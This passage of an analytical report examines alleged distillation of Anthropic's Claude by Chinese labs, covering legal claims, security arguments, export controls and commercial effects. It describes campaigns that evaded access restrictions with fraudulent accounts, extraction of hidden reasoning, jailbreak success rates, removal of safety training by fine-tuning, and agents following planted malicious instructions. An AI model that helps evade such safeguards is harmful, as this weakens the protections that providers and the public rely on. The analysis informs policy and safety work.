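*Compulife v. Newman* offers some precedent for this idea. In that 2020 decision, a federal appeals court held that a business could misappropriate a database by having a program collect millions of insurance quotes from it, even though anyone could look up a single quote for free. But *Policy Experts Urge Measured Response to Chinese AI Model Distillation Practices*, published by the intellectual property law association IIPLA, points out that the case concerned a proprietary database and copied code. Distillation does not copy the teacher's parameters, so it is closer to reverse engineering than to copying.

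Federal trade-secret law permits this kind of study. It doesn't count reverse engineering as improper means, so a company may normally buy a rival's product, take it apart and use what it learns. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* argues that a customer loses this protection by knowingly breaking a promise not to distil. It cites *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* and *Bowers v. Baystate*, in which courts enforced licence terms that restricted how buyers could use a product. Those decisions show that the promise can be a binding contract, but not that breaking it is trade-secret theft. If every such breach were theft, companies could use their terms to abolish the protection for reverse engineering.

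Deception is a better argument than the broken promise, because the federal statute lists misrepresentation among the improper means of acquiring a trade secret. Anthropic would still have to show that the deception was used to obtain a real secret. Claude's hidden reasoning is the best candidate, since Anthropic withholds it from every customer and has built defences to protect it. The claim would be strongest against Moonshot and DeepSeek, which allegedly recovered reasoning that Anthropic had hidden. Alibaba allegedly had Claude write out its reasoning in the visible reply, which a court might treat as an ordinary answer from a commercially available model.

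Lawyers disagree about whether providers could win in court. LawAI thinks the attacks the labs describe are "very unlikely to support a successful trade secret claim" under current law. Michael Ng, a lawyer quoted in Kobre & Kim's *Michael Ng featured in IAM Magazine on AI Distillation* (2026), argues that existing trade-secret law does protect providers, and that distillation is not lawful merely because it is technically possible. The trade-secrets lawyer Sarah Tishler told the New York Times in June that it was unclear whether distillation was illegal, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis*. One recent lawsuit alleged that a rival had stolen trade secrets by manipulating a model past its safeguards, but IIPLA notes that it settled before the court reached that issue.

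xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through an engineer who had worked at xAI. On 15 June 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the suit because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to take them, The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Anthropic would likewise have to connect the accounts to Alibaba as a company, and tying them to "operators affiliated with Alibaba" may not be enough.

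### Copyright in Claude's answers

Copyright helps Anthropic very little. American law protects only works by human authors, and the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing prompts alone generally doesn't make someone the author of a model's output, as Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* explains. Most of Claude's answers therefore have no copyright owner in the United States.

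If an answer did qualify for copyright, the customer would normally own it, because Anthropic's terms give customers ownership of their outputs and transfer to them any rights that Anthropic might have. The transfer applies only to customers who follow the terms, so Anthropic could claim to have kept its rights in the answers that Alibaba collected. That claim would fail if Anthropic had no rights in them. In 2023, a Beijing court recognized copyright in an AI-generated picture, but it treated the user who wrote the prompts as the author, not the company that built the model.

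### Privacy law and the users whose requests Claude received

Some of the most serious legal problems in Anthropic's September report concern the other labs' users rather than Anthropic itself. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their users' conversations into Claude, and that this was "likely inconsistent" with privacy laws and the labs' own terms of service. Xiaomi's requests allegedly contained names, contact details, company data and other sensitive information from hundreds of its users, in at least a dozen languages. Anthropic found no indication that those requests included Americans' data.

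The examples would be embarrassing in China as well as abroad, because the users' material allegedly ended up with an American company. Anthropic says a Moonshot user who was probably connected to the Chinese military uploaded surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. It also says DeepSeek relayed requests from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police department, and from a contractor whose data included working passwords for a Russian government database.

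China's Personal Information Protection Law generally requires a company to tell people who will receive their personal data abroad and to get separate consent for the transfer. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. A lab might be able to rely on a broad notice in its own terms, and Anthropic admits it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers. If a lab didn't give adequate notice, a regulator could fine it or its users could bring claims, but Anthropic couldn't bring those claims for them. Anthropic doesn't accuse Alibaba of passing on its own customers' conversations, so this ground doesn't apply to the main allegation as it stands.

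### Reaching a company in China

American fraud and computer-misuse laws can apply to people abroad who deceive an American company or break into its servers. Just Security considers a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act a more direct fit than a trade-secrets charge, but warns that an indictment of anyone in China would be difficult to enforce. The United States and China have no extradition treaty.

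An American civil judgment would be easier to enforce against Alibaba than against DeepSeek or Moonshot. Alibaba lists its shares in New York, runs a cloud business with data centres in the United States, and is suing the Defense Department in an American court. It therefore has American assets that a court could seize to pay a judgment, and a strong reason to comply with one.

The arbitration clause in Anthropic's terms also helps here. It sends most contract disputes to a single private arbitrator in San Francisco. China and the United States have both joined the New York Convention, which requires Chinese courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with some exceptions. No such treaty covers American court judgments. Anthropic would still have to show that Alibaba was a party to the contract.

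Anthropic could also sue in China. Since October 2025, China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law has forbidden businesses to obtain or use another company's lawfully held data by fraud or by evading technical controls. That covers much of what Anthropic alleges. But a Chinese judge might decide that answers sold to customers are not Anthropic's data, or that Anthropic suffered no harm in China because it refuses to offer its services there.

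Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted in February that Anthropic had announced no lawsuits against DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. By December 2026 there was still no public sign that Anthropic had sued any of the accused labs, including Alibaba, or that American prosecutors had charged anyone over the campaigns. Arbitration is private, so Anthropic could have begun a contract claim without the public knowing. An expert in Chen and Zhang's Global Times article accused Anthropic in June of using litigation to build barriers against competitors, though there was no known litigation.

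Anthropic has several reasons not to sue. A court case would let Alibaba's lawyers demand the evidence behind the attribution and probably details of Anthropic's detection methods. The contract damages could be small, and losing a trade secrets claim would leave other labs freer to distil Claude. Writing to senators instead avoids these risks, but it also means that no judge has tested Anthropic's evidence.

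### The charge of hypocrisy

When Anthropic accused the first three labs in February, much of the public response was mockery. Elon Musk wrote, "How dare they steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders??" Later allegations about xAI make his remark look worse. The argument behind the jokes has three steps: Anthropic trained Claude on other people's work without their permission; training Qwen on Claude's answers is the same kind of act; and a company that has done something to others can't complain when someone does it to them.

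The factual claim about Anthropic is largely right, though the best-known example is often misdescribed. Authors sued Anthropic for downloading about 7 million pirated books. In June 2025 a federal court in California largely accepted Anthropic's defence of training on books, ruling that training on lawfully acquired copies could be fair use, which needs no permission. But it let the claims about the pirated copies go ahead. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, in a settlement that mainly concerned how it had obtained the books.

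Other disputes about Claude's training data are still open, including a case Lichtenberg mentions over content from the discussion site Reddit. Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026) reports that units of Sony Music and Warner Music sued Anthropic in late August 2026 for what they called one of the largest "ongoing thefts of intellectual property in history". Neither their claim nor Anthropic's allegation against Alibaba has been proven.

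Anthropic is most open to criticism when its own training is compared with Alibaba's. In a 2023 submission to the US Copyright Office, quoted by Computer Weekly, Anthropic described training as an analysis of statistical relationships between words and concepts, "unrelated to any expressive purpose". Alibaba could say the same about training Qwen on Claude's answers, and it would have an easier copyright case because those answers, unlike the books Anthropic used, have no human author.

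Anthropic's defenders usually point to fraud. Just Security argues that the two cases aren't equivalent, because the Chinese labs deliberately evaded access restrictions through tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. Downloading a pirated book is a different wrong from lying to a seller about who you are, but it's less clear that it's a lesser one. The authors received nothing until they sued, while Anthropic was paid for at least some of the exchanges, unless every account used stolen payment details.

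A second defence is that Alibaba broke a contract. Authors whose books Anthropic downloaded had no contract with it, whereas Anthropic's customers accept a rule against training competitors. But many websites have terms that forbid automated collection, and Just Security concedes that American labs may often have broken such terms when they gathered training data. A company that thinks other people's terms don't bind its web crawlers is in a poor position to insist that others follow its own. Anthropic's contract claim could still succeed in court, but as a moral defence it is the weakest of the three.

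The defence based on competition is better, though it doesn't separate the cases completely. Qwen and Claude do the same work for similar customers, so a student that learns to program from Claude can replace it directly. A novel and a chatbot are different products, and most readers don't ask Claude for a substitute for a particular book. But Claude can write song lyrics, news summaries and code, which some of the people suing AI developers sell. They too complain that a machine learned from their work and now competes with them.

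Any wrongdoing by Anthropic would not invalidate its complaint, just as the police should still investigate when a car thief reports that their own car was stolen. Under the "unclean hands" rule, American courts can reject a claim by someone who has behaved badly, but the bad behaviour normally has to concern the same matter. Books that Anthropic downloaded years earlier have little to do with who opened accounts on its servers in 2026. Just Security adds that people whose copyrights an American lab infringes can sue it in American courts, as the authors did successfully, while Anthropic has no equally easy way to hold a lab in China responsible.

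The charge does weaken the broadest version of Anthropic's complaint. Anthropic can't consistently say that learning from someone's published text without permission is theft when Alibaba does it and fair use when Anthropic does. It can still object to false identities, stolen cards and evaded bans, because it would have to accept the same objection if it did those things itself. These objections also have the best legal support. Anthropic's case would be stronger if it dropped the suggestion that Alibaba stole Claude's abilities and focused on how the operators gained access.

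## The security argument and what governments have done

Companies normally enforce their own contracts, so a breach of Anthropic's terms wouldn't by itself be a reason for governments to step in. Anthropic's case for government action is about security. Its February statement makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A model distilled from Claude is unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards.
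2. Foreign labs can pass such models to armed forces, intelligence services and police, and if they publish the parameters, anyone can use them.
3. Distillation lets Chinese labs make up for the chips that American export controls deny them.
4. Governments should therefore act, together with AI companies and cloud providers.

The conclusion also assumes that governments can do something that would work.

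### Whether Claude's safeguards carry over

Some of Claude's safeguards, such as Anthropic's classifiers that block requests and its investigators who ban accounts, are separate from the model. They aren't part of the text that a lab collects, so a student model can't learn them. Claude's own refusals are text like any other answer, and a student trained on enough of them would learn to refuse too.

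A lab that wants programming skills probably collects very few refusals. Suppose Claude refuses one in 10,000 of the lab's prompts. A million exchanges would contain 100 refusals, and a filter that keeps only correct solutions would discard them. The remaining examples would not teach the student model to refuse.

The student is also unlikely to pick up the habit unnoticed from unrelated text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) found that a student model can acquire a teacher's traits from unrelated material such as lists of numbers, but the effect largely disappeared when the two had different base models, as Claude and Qwen do.

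Fine-tuning can even weaken refusals the student already had. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 2 model on the ordinary questions and answers used to train the Alpaca chatbot. The share of harmful test requests that received a fully harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. The training data didn't encourage harmful answers, but changing a model's parameters for one task can worsen its behavior on another.

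One objection is that the student's developer can add safety training afterwards. Alibaba knows how to do this, and in 2025 it published Qwen3Guard, a set of models that detect harmful requests and answers. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's models to avoid those subjects. Labs evidently add the restraints they care about, so the safety of a distilled model depends on its developer, who would have the same work to do on a model that wasn't trained on Claude's answers.

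Tests suggest that several Chinese developers have done this work poorly:

| Test | Chinese model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, January 2025: 50 harmful requests, using an automated attack | DeepSeek R1 complied with 100% | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 96%, OpenAI's o1-preview 26% |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, September 2025: harmful requests with a common jailbreak | DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% | American reference models 8% |
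| Cisco, November 2025: attacks spread over a conversation | Qwen3-32B gave way in about 86% | France's Mistral Large 2 93%, Google's small Gemma 3 26% |

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets past a model's refusals. The American centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also found that software agents built on DeepSeek's model were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

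These results support Anthropic's worry about weak safeguards but don't show that distillation is the cause. Llama did almost as badly as R1, and Mistral's model did worse than Qwen, so the developer's effort seems to matter more than its nationality. None of the tests compared a Qwen model before and after training on Claude's answers, and all of them used models older than the ones Anthropic says Alibaba trained.

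Safety training is also easy to remove from an open-weight model. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee on 20 November, put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model at a few thousand dollars in computing. This limits what Alibaba could achieve by adding safeguards to the Qwen models it publishes, though it keeps its strongest models closed. Any American developer of open-weight models faces the same limit.

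### How dangerous abilities can spread

A model with weak safeguards is a serious danger only if it is capable enough to do serious harm. Anthropic claimed that a student model that improves at general reasoning also improves at dangerous work in biology and hacking, even if the exchanges it was trained on barely cover those subjects, but it gave no figures to support this.

An earlier experiment measured a similar effect. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, fine-tuned open-weight models on a leading model's answers to harmless chemistry questions. They then measured how well the students did on dangerous chemistry tasks:

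share of the gap closed = (student after − student before) ÷ (unrestricted leading model − student before)

Training on the harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap between the students and the leading model. For example, if a student had scored 20 beforehand and the leading model 60, the student would have risen to 36. The students' base models presumably knew much of the relevant chemistry already, and the harmless answers helped them use it. A provider can't prevent this by refusing dangerous requests, because the lab never needs to make one.

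The harmless questions in that experiment were still about chemistry. Anthropic makes a broader claim, that a lab collecting mostly programming tasks can end up with a model that is more dangerous in biology. The evidence for that is weaker, since Anthropic's August risk report described its own biology results as mixed. Such a transfer is most plausible for hacking, because hacking overlaps with ordinary software engineering, which Alibaba allegedly sought. A model that can find and repair a fault in a large program has much of the skill needed to exploit one.

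Zhipu's GLM 5.3 shows how much may be at stake, though Zhipu allegedly set out to copy hacking skills rather than acquiring them as a side effect. The House Committee on Homeland Security cites an American developer's finding that the model can build complete exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system, about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST called GLM 5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. But if general reasoning makes a model dangerous, a lab that improves its model's reasoning without copying anyone creates the same danger. The security argument is then partly an argument against publishing very capable models at all.

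### Military, police and criminal users

There is good evidence that Chinese security agencies use commercial Chinese models. Just Security cites a Jamestown Foundation study that found dozens of People's Liberation Army procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek models. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology analyzed nearly 3,000 of the army's AI contracts and found systematic routes from commercial labs to military users. American officials say DeepSeek has willingly supported China's military and intelligence work.

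Anthropic's evidence is more vivid but bears less directly on distillation. The user who analysed surveillance footage from Chengdu and the engineers who built a police system allegedly received some of their answers from Claude, because Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded their requests. These cases show that such users rely on Chinese AI services, but not how useful a distilled model was to them. Anthropic's report describes no military or police user in Alibaba's case, and Alibaba says it builds its products for retail, logistics and business customers.

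Published models also reach people with no connection to the Chinese state. Several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions suffered break-ins in late September and early October 2026. The House report, citing public accounts, says the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

Claude's safeguards don't keep all such users out. The same September report describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used AI, including Claude, at every stage of its operations and targeted more than 20 organizations, many of them in Ukraine. Anthropic noticed the group and could cut it off, whereas DeepSeek can't cut off someone who runs its model on their own computer.

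### Chips and the purpose of export controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to keep its lead in computing power. According to figures in Just Security, the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, while Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The House Select Committee on China says Chinese labs depend on foreign cloud computing and their models lag because China's chipmaking is weak.

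Some people take the success of DeepSeek and others as proof that the controls have failed. Anthropic replies that this success depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and that taking them at scale requires advanced chips. On this view, distillation is a reason to keep and tighten the controls. But it can equally be seen as a way around them, because, as Lambert pointed out, a lab short of chips can partly make up for the shortage by paying to use another company's model.

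Anthropic's claim about chips is true of building a strong model but not of the copying. Collecting answers takes almost no computing power in China, and fine-tuning takes less than one might expect. A common rule of thumb for the amount of arithmetic is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens

Take a student that uses 37 billion parameters per token, like R1, and the 15 billion tokens of usable text that Alibaba might have been left with after filtering:

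6 × 37 billion × 15 billion ≈ 3.3 × 10²¹ operations

An Nvidia H100, one of the restricted chips, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. A hundred of them would finish one pass through the text in about a day. The initial training of the base model behind R1 used 14.8 trillion tokens, nearly a thousand times as many, and would take the same hundred chips more than two and a half years. Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of computing power.

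Export controls can therefore limit how good a lab's base model is and how much the lab can do after distillation, but they can hardly stop the distillation itself. How far distillation undermines the controls depends on how much computing power it saves. If a lab has a tenth of its rival's computing power and distillation lets it do three times as much with that power, the lab can do as much as if it had three tenths. The controls still hold it back, but much less than they would without distillation.

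Anthropic's version of the argument is also hard to disprove because it fits either outcome. If Chinese labs fall behind, the controls can explain it, and if they keep up, distillation can. Testing the argument would require an estimate of how far behind the labs would be without answers from American models, and the phrase "in significant part" doesn't provide one.

The chip controls also have more ordinary gaps. An American official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Chinese labs have rented restricted chips in other countries. In January, the administration itself made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200, another advanced chip, to Chinese commercial buyers.

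A Commerce Department rule aimed at the rentals took effect on 19 November. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says it should stop companies from getting round the restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. It also extends licensing to chips bound for five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. The rule may make it harder for Chinese labs to run reinforcement learning abroad, but they don't need to rent chips to collect answers through an API.

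### Warnings from the executive branch

The administration's first formal response was the White House memo of 23 April, NSTM-4, from Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, to the heads of federal agencies. Axios reports that the administration planned to give American AI companies intelligence about the campaigns and help them develop defences. Kratsios also complained that distillation can remove the guardrails that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", whereas Anthropic was worried about weapons and hacking.

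The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments. According to its cable, quoted in Collins's TechRadar article *‘Extraction and distillation’*, the aim was to warn of the risks of using distilled models and lay the groundwork for possible "follow-up and outreach". The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The joint advisory that three security agencies issued in September did name Alibaba.

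These warnings have done the accused labs little harm, and not all of them rest on evidence that outsiders can compare. In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, CyberScoop). Anthropic didn't repeat that accusation in its September report. It said that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and the attempt it described, by Zhipu, failed. The White House may have had other information. But Lambert thought the gap between the releases of Fable and Kimi K3 was too short for what the official alleged, and Anthropic had switched Fable off for part of that time.

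### What Anthropic asked Congress for

In its June letter, Anthropic asked for penalties for those who run distillation campaigns, more sharing of information about the campaigns, and clearer antitrust rules. Antitrust matters because competitors who exchange information about customers and then refuse to serve the same ones can look like a cartel. A clear legal exemption would let Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compare suspicious accounts with less fear of a lawsuit. Without limits, though, the three companies could also use the exemption to shut out a legitimate rival.

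Information sharing is the easiest of these requests to grant, and the one the White House had already promised to meet. Penalties are harder because someone has to decide which company was responsible.

Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, have announced a bill to penalize foreign companies that distil American models without permission. Both sit on the committee that received Anthropic's letter. The House counterpart, H.R. 8283, had not become law by 15 November, when a student article in the Brown Political Review, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), urged Congress to pass it. Hansen argues that the bill would give the United States time to develop its models safely. It would do so only if the penalties changed foreign labs' behaviour and American developers used the extra time for safety.

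A more modest bill appeared in October. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that it would have NIST help companies counter distillation attacks and bring the industry together on cyber defence. One sponsor told CyberScoop that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

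The House report of 20 November came from an investigation that the two committees opened in April. *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) named Alibaba among the Chinese developers of concern. The report recommends penalizing "illicit extraction", sharing threat information, finding out where Chinese models are already running in the United States, and building American open-weight alternatives. Building alternatives would help even if the allegations against Alibaba were false. The committees found that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and sanctions on a lab would not give those companies a replacement.

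### Lists, sanctions and Alibaba

The Pentagon listed Alibaba as a Chinese military company on 8 June over alleged help to China's armed forces, not over distillation. This was the only formal American measure against Alibaba in this period. Although it is not a sanction in the usual sense, the listing has barred new Pentagon contracts with Alibaba since 30 June, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Alibaba sues Pentagon over blacklist decision*, and from 2027 it will also restrict purchases of Alibaba's products through third parties.

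Alibaba sued the Defense Department later in June, arguing that the listing has no basis in fact or law and that the Pentagon did not follow a fair process (Associated Press, *Alibaba sues the U.S. Defense Department*, 2026). On 26 October a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction against a related rule, which had kept companies from winning Pentagon contracts if their lobbyists also worked for Alibaba. Alibaba had dismissed dozens of Washington lobbyists after the listing (Baptista and Chen, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*, 2026). The court will decide separately whether Alibaba stays on the list.

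An analyst quoted in Dow Jones' *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026) expected the ruling to have little financial effect because Alibaba does little business in the United States. She thought the listing could still deter American investors and partners. The listing's future is uncertain, since other companies have had some success in court. In August the drug-services company WuXi AppTec won an injunction that blocked its listing, and an appeals court ordered a lower court to reconsider the case of DJI, the drone maker.

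The Commerce Department's Entity List is a stronger tool. American companies need a licence to export to anyone on it, and the department can make refusal the default. Just Security proposes adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The legal standard for listing a company is "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, so the department could act on evidence that would not win a lawsuit. A company could therefore face heavy restrictions without anyone having publicly tested the claim that it was responsible.

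The administration has held off blacklisting DeepSeek. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Diplomacy is a likely reason, since the United States and China have a trade truce. Just Security also warns that China could answer sanctions by restricting exports of critical minerals, for which the United States has few substitutes.

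A listing also probably wouldn't stop distillation. The department put Zhipu on the list in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's armed forces. Anthropic says Zhipu still ran two distillation campaigns in 2026. Zhipu then released the model that worries the House committees most. A listing restricts what American companies may sell, and Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude to Chinese labs. The accounts used for distillation got past that refusal with false identities, and they could get past a government ban the same way.

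A listing could still hurt a lab by cutting off its legal supply of American chips. Just Security suggests a new sanctions programme that could affect distillation more directly by targeting individual engineers and the operators of proxy services. The operators seem the better target, because many labs rely on the same proxy services, which need banks and payment companies to stay in business. Customers could move to new services, though, as they have moved to new accounts.

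### The June restrictions on Anthropic's own models

The Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models, two days after the date on the letter in which Anthropic asked Washington to protect its models from China. Because of the restrictions, no customer could use either model when the letter became public.

Both positions treat access to very capable models as a matter of national security. But the restrictions could not have stopped the campaign described in the letter. Alibaba's alleged targets were Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and the traffic Anthropic attributes to the company continued through July. The government could restrict an American seller much more easily than a lab in China, and customers who had done nothing wrong lost access.

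The shutdown was temporary. By 10 September Anthropic had also released Fable 5.1, and its threat report described Fable as its top generally accessible model. Mythos remained closed to the public, as it had been before June.

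## What copying does to the business of frontier developers

Anthropic lost sales while Fable and Mythos were shut down. Copying could do more lasting damage, because a developer can't sell a model's answers without also showing them to its rivals. The developer has to recover the cost of research, failed experiments and training from those sales, while a follower can skip some of the research and offer a cheaper substitute. The developer's earnings then depend on how long the substitute takes to appear.

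### How a shorter lead becomes a loss

In a hypothetical case, a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month above its running costs. Once a rival offers something equally good, price competition eliminates those earnings.

unrecovered cost = development cost − monthly earnings × months of lead

With a six-month lead, the model earns $3 billion, which just covers its cost. If copying cuts the lead to four months, it earns only $2 billion, and the developer loses $1 billion. A developer that expects four-month leads would be unwise to spend more than $2 billion on its next model. Followers would then have a weaker model to copy, so heavy copying could eventually slow their progress too.

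Real sales don't stop as soon as a rival arrives. If the leader kept half its monthly earnings, it would make up the missing $1 billion in another four months. Copying also explains only part of how quickly followers catch up. If they would have needed five months without it, copying costs the leader one month's earnings, or $500 million.

The six months in the example are realistic. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic上市第四日破发* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from model versions released in the previous six months. Older versions can lose revenue even without pressure from rivals, because Anthropic itself keeps replacing them with new ones, so a student trained on the spring version of Claude has to compete with the autumn version.

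### The cost of developing and the cost of collecting

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That total covers the whole company, so it doesn't measure the cost of developing any one model.

The cost of collecting answers is easier to estimate. Anthropic's list price for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 is $5 per million tokens sent to the model and $25 per million tokens it writes. The table applies those prices to the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, assuming 10,000 tokens sent in each. The 25,000 in the last row is the top of the range Lambert assumed for earlier campaigns.

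| Tokens Claude wrote per exchange (assumed) | Cost of Claude's text | Total with the tokens sent |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $1.9 million | $9.4 million |
| 2,000 | $7.6 million | $15.1 million |
| 5,000 | $18.9 million | $26.4 million |
| 25,000 | $94 million | $102 million |

Agents resend the whole conversation with each request, so the number of tokens sent could be several times higher, but Anthropic gives a large discount on text it has just processed. Subscriptions can also cost less than list prices, and a collector who pays with a stolen card spends very little.

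At 2,000 tokens per exchange, the collection would have cost about 0.5% of the $3 billion in the invented example. A follower would also have to pay for the rest of its training, but the answers are so cheap that raising API prices would hardly deter a large company from collecting them.

ChinaTechNews (2026), citing Bloomberg, claims that unauthorized distillation costs Silicon Valley's labs billions of dollars a year. Unpaid bills can't account for much of that if the largest known campaign against Anthropic was worth about $15 million at list prices. Nearly all of the loss would have to be sales lost to cheaper rivals, so the estimate depends on how many of those customers would otherwise have paid American prices. Customers in China shouldn't count towards Anthropic's share of the loss, since Anthropic refuses to sell to them.

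### How far behind the followers are

The usual way to measure a model's lag is to find how long ago a leading model first reached its test score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this on 3 December and found that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, puts it at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and Epoch AI's average for 2026 is also four months. The lag in hacking is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI that ranks Zhipu's GLM 5.3 as the best open-weight model in that field.

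It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin didn't take this projection seriously, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka still found a lag of about three months.

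If copying were steadily reducing the leaders' advantage, their average lead across many tests should have shrunk as the alleged campaigns grew. It hadn't by June. But followers might have fallen further behind without copying, and Dborin's data ends before most of the traffic in Anthropic's September count.

None of these figures measures Alibaba's best work, because it keeps its strongest Qwen models closed.

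### Whether copying destroys the leader's advantage

Anthropic's sales have grown very fast despite a lead of only three to five months. Its revenue rose 45% in the third quarter to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls disappointing by the company's own standards. He gives three explanations, none of which involves Chinese copies: customers disliked several Opus models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and Fable had problems with data retention.

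American rivals seem to be the more immediate threat. Huxiu reports that Rippling, an American business-software company, cut the share it gives Anthropic from 57% in May to 18% in October and raised OpenAI's to 52%. Programming tasks that cost $8.40 with Claude cost $4.38 with Google's Gemini, which got the same score. In the invented example, a developer whose lead over OpenAI lasts two months loses $2 billion whether or not anyone in China copies its model.

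The Rippling case also shows that a popular product like Claude Code doesn't keep customers from switching for long. Anthropic may try to make switching harder. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* suggests that the company could buy other software companies, build Claude into their products and block competing models. A competitor couldn't copy that kind of advantage by training a model on Claude's answers.

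Computing power protects the leader because a follower needs chips to train its model and more chips to serve customers. Publishing the model removes the second need, because American companies can then run it on their own hardware. One of them, Fireworks, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts that at twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. But Fireworks collects the fees, so a lab that publishes its model can take customers from Anthropic without earning revenue from them.

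This arrangement also weakens the argument that businesses won't trust Chinese models. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Fortune in June that businesses, especially American ones, did not yet trust the models enough to use them. By November two House committees had found that many American companies were using them. A company that runs Kimi on an American server doesn't have to send its data to China, although it still has to trust how Moonshot trained the model.

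Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power can also become a burden. Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. Huxiu reports that one deal, with xAI and SpaceX, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered. Anthropic would owe the same amount even if a competitor released a copy early and sales fell, so a shorter lead hurts Anthropic more than it would hurt a company with flexible costs.

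A developer that relies only on distilling a rival's model can't take the overall lead, because the rival is already working on its next model. To get ahead, it would have to find improvements that aren't in any model it distills. Moonshot and Alibaba both do their own research, so neither depends purely on distillation.

The leader also has models that it doesn't sell. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. If the strongest models speed up research inside the company, it can pull ahead using answers that outsiders don't see. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless this works.

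Copying may well shorten the leader's advantage, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that it destroys it. The example shows how expensive losing even one month could be.

### What analysts said about the share offering

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it accused Alibaba. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, how investors would react. Ritter said the accusation could make Anthropic look like a strategic company in the rivalry with China, or make investors doubt its future profits. He thought the doubt about profits would dominate.

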